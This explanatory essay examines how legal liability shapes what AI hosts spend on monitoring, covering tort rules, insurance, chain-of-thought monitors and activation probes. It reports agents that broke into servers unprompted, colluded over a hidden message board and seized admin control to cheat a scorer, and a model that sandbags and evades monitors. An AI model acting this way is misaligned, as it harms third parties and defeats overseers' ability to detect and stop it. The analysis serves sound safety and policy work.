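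The Hangzhou Internet Court was more explicit in a later case, reported in January 2026. A user sued an AI company after its chatbot gave him false information about a university and promised to compensate him if it was wrong. The court decided the chatbot could not make a binding promise for the company. It also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault. He lost, partly because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

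If the supplier were in China and sued a Chinese host over Kimi, it would probably face the same test. The host's duties towards the public would help show what reasonable care required, but the supplier would have to prove that the host had failed to take that care and that this had led to the break-in. The rulings so far concern pictures and false information, where a host can compare an output with a known character or warn users not to trust it. Neither precaution would have protected the supplier, because it never used the model and the agent entered its server with a working password.

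## How liability changes what a host spends on monitoring

The hacked supplier's best claim is that the host was careless, and a host can guard against such claims by monitoring its models. Monitoring costs money, and a host that cares only about profit will buy it if the damages it avoids exceed the cost:

q × d × L > C

L is the harm the host can expect from its models if it does not monitor them. Monitoring prevents a share d of that harm and costs C. The remaining term, q, is the chance that the host pays for harm its models have done.

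In a hypothetical example, a host expects its models to cause $10 million of harm a month. Monitoring would cost $2 million and prevent $6 million of that harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the host expects to pay for only a share q of the harm, monitoring saves it q × $6 million, so it monitors only if q is above one third.

The value of q can easily be lower than that. A victim has to discover that an AI agent did the damage, trace the agent to the host, win or settle the case, and collect the money. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the host pays for about 24% of the harm and does not monitor. Discovery may be the hardest step. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

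A profit-seeking host adds monitoring until the last dollar it spends saves it only a dollar in damages. If q is one half, it stops when that last dollar still prevents two dollars of harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy of deployers, each choosing how much effort to put into verifying what its AI does. In the model, they all do too little whenever they bear only part of the harm, and their effort falls to zero as that part does. The shortfall is worse because one firm's checking produces tools, legal precedents and safety knowledge that other firms use for free.

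The condition leaves out other reasons to monitor, such as the contract terms under which AWS checks Claude traffic. If monitoring also brought the host $1 million of extra business a month, monitoring would be worth buying if q were above one sixth. The condition also treats q as fixed, although monitoring can create evidence that raises q.

### Negligence and strict liability as incentives

To compare the two rules, suppose that every victim with a valid claim sues and collects. Under strict liability, the host in the example pays $10 million a month in damages if it doesn't monitor. If it does, it pays $2 million for monitoring and $4 million in damages for the harm that monitoring doesn't prevent.

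Under negligence, a court might weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a common formula, in which a party is careless if the probability of harm times its size exceeds the burden of avoiding it, and notes that scholars dispute it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says the judges in the *T.J. Hooper* tugboat case similarly compared the cost of a working radio with the value of the lost cargo. Monitoring that costs $2 million and prevents $6 million of harm is clearly justified under this test, so a host that doesn't monitor is careless and owes damages, while a host that does monitor owes nothing for the $4 million of harm that remains.

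Monitoring is the cheaper choice under either liability rule. Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, find that both rules push online platforms towards efficient care. They also note that more users bring a platform more revenue but increase the harm, and here the two rules have different effects.

Suppose the host earns $5 million a month before it pays for monitoring or damages. Under negligence it keeps $3 million and has an incentive to take on more customers. Under strict liability it loses $1 million, so it has to raise its prices, drop its riskiest customers or close. Closing is the right result if the $5 million reflects the service's full value. But if customers get far more value from the model than they pay, strict liability could shut down a service that was worth its risks.

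Under strict liability, a court has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. Under negligence, it also has to establish what monitoring the host had, what better monitoring would have cost and how much it would have caught. The supplier must prove much of this from outside the company, which lowers q. But a careless host may owe more than the harm that monitoring would have prevented. If the court cannot tell which break-ins monitoring would have stopped and makes the host pay the full $10 million, the host will monitor once q exceeds one fifth.

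A product claim would spare the supplier only some of this work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American courts adopted strict liability for defective products because injured customers had trouble proving carelessness, but that a claimant who blames a product's design must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

Negligence law can also tie a host's spending to what other hosts spend. Under the English *Bolam* rule, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts the practice. A court that applied this rule to hosts might excuse light monitoring if enough of the industry thought it adequate. The American court that decided the tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*, would not have excused it on that ground, because it held that a whole industry's practice can fall short of reasonable care.

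Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*) that liability works even when nobody in government knows how to make AI safe, because it leaves that problem to the companies with the expertise. The argument is stronger for strict liability, under which a host gains from any method that works. In a negligence case, someone has to name the precaution that the host failed to take, so a host gains little by trying a method that no court has heard of.

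Strict liability already applies to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts are slow to extend the list. Courts also usually decline to apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. That limit would protect Moonshot, which has published Kimi's weights, more than it would protect a host that runs the model on machines it controls.

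### When the host cannot pay

Liability gives a host less reason to prevent a rare loss larger than its assets than to prevent frequent small losses with the same expected harm. Suppose that each month there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected harm is again $10 million a month, and monitoring would again prevent 60% of it for $2 million, but the host has only $100 million in assets. It cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $100,000 a month, and monitoring would save it $60,000. It won't spend $2 million to save that much, even if a court is certain to find it liable. At these odds, a host would need more than $3.3 billion in assets before monitoring paid for itself.

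People and firms with limited assets tend to take too little care and to engage in risky activities too often, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Steven Shavell showed this in 1986, in what *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) credits as the first rigorous treatment. A small host might therefore monitor quite well for everyday fraud, where it can pay damages out of revenue, and ignore rare disasters that would bankrupt it anyway.

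Large companies have the same problem with larger losses. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that tort law gives a company no financial reason to avoid the part of a loss that exceeds its capitalisation. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

### Insurance, caps and punitive damages

A legislature could make hosts buy insurance. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before they can be certified. If the host with $100 million bought $10 billion of cover at a price that matched its risk, its premium would be $10 million a month without monitoring and $4 million with it. The $6 million saving would be three times the cost of monitoring.

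For insurance to encourage careful monitoring, the insurer must be able to see how well the host monitors and adjust the premium to match. With a flat premium, an insured host has even less reason to be careful, because it no longer risks its own $100 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that this problem, called moral hazard, is typically worse when a policy covers harm to other people, because people insured against their own injuries still have a reason to avoid them. Liability insurance also covers only what the host is liable for, so if the law doesn't make a host pay for a stranger's financial losses, its insurer has no reason to care about them.

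Insurers may not offer enough cover either. Weil told AXRP that policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. If the host could get only $1 billion of cover, monitoring would reduce a risk-based premium by $600,000 a month, far less than the monitoring would cost. Insurers would also have few past AI disasters on which to base their prices.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with a similar problem in American nuclear power. Each operator carries private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators pay into a common pool. The Act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that the scheme compensates victims quickly but doesn't limit how much damage an accident can do.

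Such a pool would give AI hosts a reason to watch one another. But a nuclear operator needs a licence and can't easily hide a reactor, while anyone can download Kimi and rent a server. Hosts outside the pool would contribute nothing, and those inside would pay for other hosts' mistakes however well they had monitored. Like a shortage of assets, the cap would also limit what a host could have to pay. In the example, any cap below $3.3 billion would make it cheaper not to monitor. Kierans and colleagues see the cap partly as a reward that could persuade AI companies to adopt strict safety standards certified by a federal body. The host would then monitor to keep its certificate, so the scheme would depend on how well the certifier inspected hosts.

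Weil proposes charging companies punitive damages for disasters their AI systems risked but did not cause. A court would add these damages when a system causes a harm small enough to compensate, but in a way that could have gone much worse. In one of his examples, a system has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, or $1 billion at the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use. Courts would spread that sum over the cases that victims can bring, and would put most of it on cases where preventing the small harm would also have made the disaster less likely.

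For the host in the example, punitive damages would have to average $10 million a month. If a near miss happened every month, the host could probably pay. If one happened every ten months, the damages for each would have to be $100 million, which is everything the host owns. If the disaster happened without a near miss first, there would be no earlier case in which a court could award these damages.

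American law would have to change as well. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to ordinary damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. At nine to one, the supplier's $200,000 loss would allow $1.8 million in punitive damages. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe after hearing opposing experts. Weil isn't very worried about errors in these estimates, because if they are random, companies would still expect to pay roughly the right amount. But there is little experience to show that they would be random.

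### Making someone other than the wrongdoer pay

When wrongdoers can't pay, the law can turn to someone who could have stopped them. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when this makes sense for parties who are neither the main authors of misconduct nor its main beneficiaries, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. An LSE blog post on internet intermediaries summarises his four conditions:

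- Ordinary enforcement fails to deter some clearly undesirable conduct.
- The gatekeeper has no incentive of its own to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper is in a good position to prevent it, whatever other options the wrongdoer has.
- The cost of making the gatekeeper cooperate is reasonable.

A simpler test is to identify the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's version of this idea to AI agents, but adds that if several parties can each reduce the harm, those that aren't liable will probably invest too little in doing so.

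Hua and Spier work out how much liability a gatekeeper should bear. In their 2024 model, a platform charges firms for access to its users and can pay to detect and block harmful firms. Harmful firms know that they are harmful, and they gain more from each interaction than safe firms do.

The model also applies to a host and its customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmful customer gains $14 from each use of an AI model and has a 20% chance of causing $100 of harm, while a safe customer gains $5 and has a 2% chance of causing the same harm. If customers had to pay for all the harm they caused, harmful ones would expect to pay $20 in damages for a $14 gain, so they would stay away and the host wouldn't need to be liable. If customers can pay only somewhat more than half of the damage, the host can raise its price until only the safe ones remain, though it may not do so unless it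 is partly liable itself. If customers can pay less than $50 of each $100, harmful ones will pay more for access than safe ones. Raising the price would then drive away the safe customers first, so the host has to find and block the harmful ones.

Now suppose that customers cannot pay any damages. A host without liability charges $5, the most that safe customers will pay. It earns the same $5 from harmful customers, so it has no reason to block them. If the host is liable for the full $100, each harmful use brings in $5 and costs $20 in expected damages, so the host would spend up to $15 to prevent one. That is too much in Hua and Spier's framework, because they count the harmful customer's $14 gain as a benefit, and each harmful use therefore leaves society only $6 worse off. By their formula, the best rule makes the host pay $55 for each $100 of harm, so that the host also loses $6 on each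 harmful use.

This argument for partial liability looks weak when the customer is a criminal. If a hacker's profits aren't counted as a benefit to society, full liability gives the host the right incentive. Mistakes in monitoring are also a reason not to reduce liability. A host that sometimes blocks harmless customers loses their fees and so monitors less, and Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability is then at least as high as it would be without those mistakes.

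They also find that liability is less necessary when users bear the harm themselves and can see how hard the platform works to prevent it, because those users will pay more for a safer service. That might apply to a retailer worried about its own data, but it doesn't apply to the supplier, which bought nothing from the host.

The model fits deliberate misuse better than it fits the purchasing agent. The retailer didn't know that its agent would break into a server, so neither a higher price nor a background check would have kept the retailer away. The host would have had to monitor the agent to prevent the break-in.

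The table applies these tests to a firm such as OpenAI that hosts its own model, to an independent host of Kimi, and to the owner of the machines that a host rents.

| Test | Developer that hosts its own model | Independent host of an open-weight model | Hardware owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have its own reasons to prevent harm? | Some, since an incident damages its brand | Fewer, since customers may blame the developer | Few, unless its own machines are at risk |
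| Can it stop a harmful request? | Yes | Yes | Only by cutting off the whole host |
| Can a refused wrongdoer go elsewhere? | Only to a different model, if no other firm hosts this one | Yes, to another host or a private machine | Often, to another cloud |
| What can it do most cheaply? | Train a safer model and monitor it | Monitor, and choose a safer model | Check who its tenants are |
| Would liability help if customers could not pay? | Yes | Yes, if the host can pay | Mainly by making it refuse or charge risky tenants |

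The case for liability is strongest when the developer also hosts the model. If the model breaks into a system without being told to, the company is more like the wrongdoer than a gatekeeper, and it can change both the model's training and the monitoring.

An independent host can still monitor the model in use at the lowest cost, particularly when the developer is abroad and the customer has little money. But a hacker turned away by one host of Kimi can go to another host, so making a single host liable may move the harm instead of preventing it. The host may also have too little money to pay damages.

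*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that whoever adapts an open model for a specific purpose should be liable first. That would be the host if it fine-tunes Kimi, or the retailer if the retailer does the adapting. For systems that continue to change in use, the paper recommends making developers and deployers jointly liable, so that they have to work together on fixes. Weil explains that in most American states a claimant can collect the whole award from any one of the liable parties, which must then recover the others' shares from them. A host in Ohio with money could therefore end up paying Moonshot's share.

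The hardware owner does worst on these tests because it sees little of what its tenants do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would make each party liable for failures in the layer of the system that it controls, and an agent's commands are not in the hardware owner's layer. Hua and Spier's model suggests that liability can help even when a party can't detect wrongdoers, because the party will raise its prices and some wrongdoers will leave. But if the most dangerous tenants are willing to pay the most, higher rents would drive out the careful ones first.

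### When one party's liability weakens another's checking

Making everyone who can prevent harm partly liable can weaken monitoring, because people check less when someone else will pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies this problem in a model with one AI developer and one user.

The user is an expert, such as a doctor deciding whether to operate. Operating benefits the doctor but may injure the patient. An AI system recommends whether to operate, but it sometimes hallucinates, and then its advice is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay to check a recommendation, though checking catches only some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but the doctor can't see how much the developer has spent.

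If the doctor is liable, she checks the AI's advice whenever that is worth the effort. But the developer invests nothing in making the AI reliable, because the doctor won't pay extra for reliability she can't see. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the doctor has less to lose and may follow bad advice without checking it. A doctor who cares a lot about her reputation may then avoid the AI altogether, because she knows she won't bother to check it.

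Making the doctor liable can therefore be the better rule only if it gets her to check. With the values used to plot the model, a liable doctor checks the AI's recommendations to operate when it is between about 14% and 89% reliable. Below that range she ignores them, and above it she trusts them without checking. Once the technology is reliable enough, developer liability is always better in the model, since it at least leads to further investment.

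Better checking by the doctor can also weaken the developer's incentive to improve the system. If the doctor catches 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer pays for only the remaining 20%, so its reward for improving the system falls by 80%. De Chiara and colleagues show that the developer may then invest less than would be best for the two parties combined.

The paper also considers a compromise in which the doctor is liable unless she checks, and the developer is liable if she does. This produces more checking than making either party always liable, but some of it is wasted because she does it only to shift liability to the developer. A court would have to verify that she had checked, and in some cases what she had found. If the system is so reliable that nobody checks it, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. Splitting the damages involves a similar trade-off: as the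 doctor's share rises, she checks more but the developer invests less.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a very different result in an appendix, where the provider of a model is liable for accidents at the firms that build on it. The provider and the firms negotiate a fee for each token (a short piece of text) the model processes. Making the provider liable leaves safety investment and everyone's profits unchanged, and the fees rise to cover its liability. The two papers' results probably differ because the parties can bargain over different things. If both sides can see what safety measures they are paying for, they can agree on the same measures whoever is liable. De Chiara and colleagues likewise find that user liability works perfectly when everyone can observe the AI's reliability. Neither result helps much if the host's customers can't tell how well it monitors.

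*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) finds a similar tension in online shopping. A platform that can choose its share of liability takes none, because accepting some would lead its sellers to invest less in safety. A law that forces liability on the platform can leave consumers better or worse off, but it encourages the platform to screen out sellers who couldn't pay damages.

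An independent host of Kimi has both problems. In relation to Moonshot, it is like the doctor, because it relies on a model whose safety it can't fully assess, and making it liable gives Moonshot little direct reason to improve the model. In relation to the retailer, it is like the developer. If the retailer knows that the host will pay for a break-in, it has less reason to limit what its purchasing agent can log in to, even though such limits may cost less than any precaution the host could take. Leaving the retailer liable for part of the damage would preserve its reason to set those limits, but would somewhat weaken the host's incentive to monitor.

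## What hosts can detect by reading a model's reasoning and internal states

The amount of harm that monitoring prevents and its cost both depend on the tools a host can use. The simplest tool is a filter that checks prompts and answers. A host that controls its machines can also use a second model to read the first model's chain of thought, or run an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model as it runs. Most published tests of these tools come from developers that host their own models, so independent hosts have less evidence to rely on.

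### From a log to an alert

In the case of the purchasing agent that broke into the supplier's server, a chain-of-thought monitor would read the host's log. Kimi's host records the retailer's instructions, the model's written reasoning, each command the model requests and the result. The log would include the password the agent found online and probably a sentence or two in which the model decides to try it.

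The host's software sends this log to the monitor, which is usually another language model, along with written instructions. The host might instruct the monitor to check whether the agent is using access that nobody gave it, and to return a score from 0 to 100 with the passage that best supports it. The host then decides what each score triggers. A session that scores 20 might just stay in the log, and one that scores 60 might go to a stronger model or a human reviewer. If a session scores 95, the system might stop it immediately and page someone on call.

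OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes monitors that check reasoning, tool use and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity appears. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

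Thirty minutes would have been too slow for the supplier, because an agent with a working password can log in and corrupt a database in seconds. To prevent the damage, the host would have had to check the command before releasing it to the retailer's software. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check. In "auto-review" mode, another model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, then either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. Such checks make the customer wait and can interrupt legitimate work by mistake, so a host has reason to use them only for risky commands and check everything else afterwards.

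### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

In the published comparisons, monitoring only what an agent does usually catches less than also reading its reasoning. But it would be simpler for a host, and it would work for models that write no reasoning.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025), an early comparison, tested how well GPT-4o could detect reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating, by o3-mini on coding tasks. GPT-4o reportedly detected 95% of cases when it could read o3-mini's reasoning and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o is the weaker model, so the more useful result for an independent host may be that a monitor doesn't have to be as capable, or as expensive, as the model it watches.

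In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues tested many more models and tasks. They gave a monitor either the model's reasoning alone, its actions and final answer alone, or all three. It is hard to know the right answer in such experiments, so the researchers used several workarounds. In one, they set an impossible coding task. If the model's code passed every test, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should have been able to tell. In another, they changed something in the prompt, measured whether the model's behaviour shifted, and checked whether the monitor could find the cause.

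They scored each monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of bad cases caught × share of harmless cases left alone

A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors given only the model's actions did poorly, those given only its reasoning did much better, and those given everything generally did best. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a summary of the work, concludes that most leading reasoning models are fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so.

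Reading an agent's reasoning helps more when its actions reveal less. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that it helped when an agent revealed a hidden side task in its reasoning but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The researchers still used actions alone for their main results, because a host may not have the reasoning or may not be able to trust it. In the supplier's case, a monitor that saw the agent find a password on a public web page and then log in to another company's server might not need the reasoning. It would need the reasoning more if the agent had read the password in an ordinary-looking document and the login resembled a normal purchase.

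*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) shows that monitoring only a model's actions can work well on some tasks and poorly on others. With one small model, a monitor that saw only actions scored about 96% on a task about legal judgements and 80% on one about knowledge, but about 4% on tasks about health and safety. Scores were much higher overall when the monitor could read the model's reasoning.

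A host can also improve monitoring by paying for more computing. Guan and colleagues found that models generally became easier to monitor as their reasoning got longer. A host could therefore replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The answers would be similar and the reasoning easier to monitor, but the total computing bill would rise. The monitor also did better when it had more time to think, especially if it could see the model's chain of thought. In preliminary tests, it also helped to ask the model follow-up questions and show the monitor the model's reasoning about them.

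### False alarms among millions of sessions

Laboratory scores like these give little indication of how many alerts a host would have to deal with. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, makes this point about OpenAI's breach in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that detecting misconduct in one agent's record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of such records.

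Harmful sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a host handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It scores an excellent 0.98 on the measure Guan and colleagues use. But each day it flags 99 harmful sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in a thousand is real. If a person spends five minutes on each alert, the host needs more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

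The host can do better by sending flagged sessions to a second, more careful monitor, or by raising the threshold for an alert. The table compares the options using invented prices: one cent for the first check of a session, ten cents for the second, and $5 for a person to review an alert. The stricter monitor in the last row catches only 70% of harmful sessions but wrongly flags one harmless session in 100,000.

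| Setup | Alerts for people to review each day | Harmful sessions caught | Total daily cost | Cost per harmful session caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | About 100,100 | 99 | $600,000 | $6,100 |
| Two monitors in sequence | About 1,100 | 98 | $115,000 | $1,200 |
| One monitor with a stricter threshold | About 170 | 70 | $101,000 | $1,400 |

Liability affects which of these setups a host would buy. Suppose each harmful session causes $10,000 of damage on average, catching it prevents all of the damage, and the host pays for 24% of the harm it causes, as in the earlier example. Each catch then saves the host $2,400. A single monitor with human review of every alert loses money, but the other two setups save more than they cost. Two monitors catch 28 more harmful sessions than the strict threshold for about $15,000 more, or a little over $500 each, so the host would choose two monitors.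 If the host paid for only 4% of the harm, each catch would save it $400, and it would buy none of the three setups.

The two-monitor figures are based on the optimistic assumption that the monitors make unrelated mistakes. A security firm testing a client's servers with permission uses much the same commands and reasoning as an attacker. Both monitors would probably flag the firm, because neither has access to the contract that permits the test. The more such customers a host has, the less the second monitor helps. The host could ask them to register in advance, but it would then have to verify their claims.

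One cent is also too little for a long session, because an agent that works for days produces far more text to check than a customer's request for a recipe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 or so agent transcripts it received (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The comparison is rough because the credits also paid for experiments and for analysing a huge store of messages, and because routine monitoring involves simpler questions.

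### When the reasoning is a poor guide

A host can detect harmful behaviour by reading a model's reasoning only if the reasoning contains evidence of it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for this monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning to solve hard problems, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must catch the harmful behaviour, and do so better than it could from the model's actions alone.

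The most disputed condition is that the text reflects the computation. A model may reach an answer first and write a justification afterwards. It may also need to write text to reach an answer, even if the words don't match the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) examined cases in which a nudge in the prompt had changed a model's behaviour, and concluded that monitoring can be unreliable even when the monitor has the full chain of thought and the exact nudge to look for.

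Guan and colleagues reply that a monitor only has to predict the behaviour that matters, such as whether the agent will do damage, so the reasoning doesn't have to be a complete record of what happened inside the model. How much the objection counts therefore depends on the harm. A small bias in how a model rates loan applicants may leave no trace in the text, but a break-in takes many steps, and a monitor has much more to find if the model has to plan them in writing.

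That argument is weaker for models that can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

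The decline also appeared when monitors could see everything. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that this kind of monitorability was "significantly lower" for Astra across most lengths of output. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can complete many more tasks without a chain of thought. They also cite press reports, which OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed, that Astra has a "looped" design, in which the model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes.

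These results are consistent with Astra behaving as well as Sol or better. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. But if those flags came partly from reading the reasoning, a model that puts less incriminating material in its reasoning would get fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

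Other developers report smaller changes. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. It judged that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for length. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control than Mythos Preview under the most effective prompt. Penalising bad thoughts during training may also teach a model to hide them.

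These reports are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman checked whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published a measure for each of the five conditions. Each measure had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. Courts and insurers would need the missing figures to judge how well a host monitors. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to raw reasoning and relevant details of a model's design so they can check the companies' claims.

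### Activation probes

An activation probe does not depend on what the model chooses to write. To build one, a host collects examples of the thing it wants to detect, such as requests for help with hacking, along with harmless examples that look similar. It runs them all through the model and saves the activations from one or more layers. A simple training program then finds a set of weights that separates the two groups. In the most basic design, the probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results:

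score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the activation, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant that shifts the score up or down. A higher score means the activation looks more like those from the harmful examples. When the model is in use, the host computes this score for each piece of text and raises an alert if it passes a threshold.

The probe needs little extra compute because it uses activations that the model has already computed. Suppose an activation contains 8,000 numbers and the model uses 30 billion weights to produce each piece of text. The model then does about 30 billion multiplications and the probe adds 8,000, less than a millionth as many. A separate monitor model has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in 2025, were separate models that screened prompts and answers, and they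 increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that combines probes with separate classifiers. A light check screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. The system used about one fortieth of the computing of a version that ran the full classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. For the host with 10 million sessions a day, that rate would mean about 5,000 refusals if each session counted once, far fewer than the 100,000 false alarms in the example. If almost all of those sessions were harmless, the refusals would still annoy thousands of customers a day.

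Google DeepMind found that probes could fail in conditions that differed from their training. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) tested probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because a single harmful passage can disappear in an average over thousands of harmless ones. New probe designs handled long prompts better, but the probes also needed more varied training examples to cope with other changes, such as conversations with many turns. Pairing a probe with a language model that checked uncertain cases gave the best accuracy for its cost. Google used the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

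Both companies were mainly trying to catch people who ask a model for something harmful. The retailer asked for nothing harmful, so a probe trained on such requests might not flag its prompt. To catch the purchasing agent, the host would need a probe for something like "the model is about to use access it shouldn't have", and convincing examples of that behavior. Guan and colleagues designed their tests so that researchers could also apply them to activations, which would allow a direct comparison with chain-of-thought monitoring. Neither company's production results show how well a probe would detect an agent that breaks the law on its own initiative.

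A probe also gives a reviewer only a number, while a chain-of-thought monitor can point to the sentence in which the model decided to use the password. A host would probably use the probe to choose which sessions to examine, then have a language model or a person read the logs.

Most other interpretability tools are still for research. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break an activation down into thousands of separate features, which researchers then try to label. They can suggest what a model is representing even when no one has decided in advance what to look for. But the labels are uncertain, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes did better at spotting harmful requests. The July 2026 work by Gurnee and others on verbalizable representations, the internal states that a model can put into words, is also still research. Work of this kind may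 eventually help to show when a model's written reasoning leaves something out, but hosts can't yet use it to flag problems automatically in every session.

### Which tools each firm can use

A developer that hosts its own model has the most options. OpenAI, for example, can read Astra's raw reasoning, train probes on its activations and change how it trains the next version. It also has training records that show how the model behaved before release, and it can set the length of the model's reasoning.

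An independent host of an open-weight model can also do most of this. OpenAI's summary lists Kimi K2 Thinking among the outside models that expose their full chain of thought. A host of Kimi can also read its activations, but it would have to train its own probes, because a probe built for Gemini would not work on Kimi. Fine-tuning can change activations, so the host should test its probes again after each update. OpenAI has released some of its monitorability tests and the code for its scoring method, which gives other hosts a starting point. It left out the tests that rely on private or restricted data, and it does not plan to maintain the sample software that shows how to run the released tests.

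A small host is more likely to lack the staff to gather examples, set the thresholds and respond to alerts at night. It might buy these services from a specialist, but the specialist would then have to see the host's customers' data.

A reseller has fewer options. It buys access to a model through another firm's interface and resells it, perhaps inside its own app. It can monitor its customers' prompts, the model's answers and any tool calls that pass through its systems. If the upstream host sends only a summary of the reasoning, the reseller can monitor only the summary, and it can't run a probe without access to the activations. AWS, which hosts Claude on Bedrock, is in a better position, although its contract with Anthropic may limit what it can inspect.

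A hardware owner needs access to its tenants' software to use either tool. Making the owner liable for an agent's commands would therefore push it towards demanding that access or refusing tenants whose monitoring it couldn't verify.

### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had all of these tools in July 2026 but learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only several days after it ended. According to its technical report, OpenAI had long used chain-of-thought monitoring, but mainly on models that its staff used for coding. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, which counted as research.

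The company was not blind to what the agents were doing. A separate security tool watched its network, and staff noticed several signs of trouble:

- On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On June 27, the security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
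- On July 5, after an internal system had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the system offline and added protections, and the tests resumed on July 7.
- Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16, without OpenAI having connected it to its own agents.
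- On July 19, another alert from the security tool led to an investigation, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach.

Eight weeks passed between the first of these signs and the discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them. Much of the trouble came after detection. Investigators found the message board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in early July. A better monitor would have given them clearer evidence, but someone would still have had to stop the test.

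METR's investigation with the AI safety group Redwood Research shows that the agents' reasoning contained a lot of evidence. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found one another through a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how that scorer worked.

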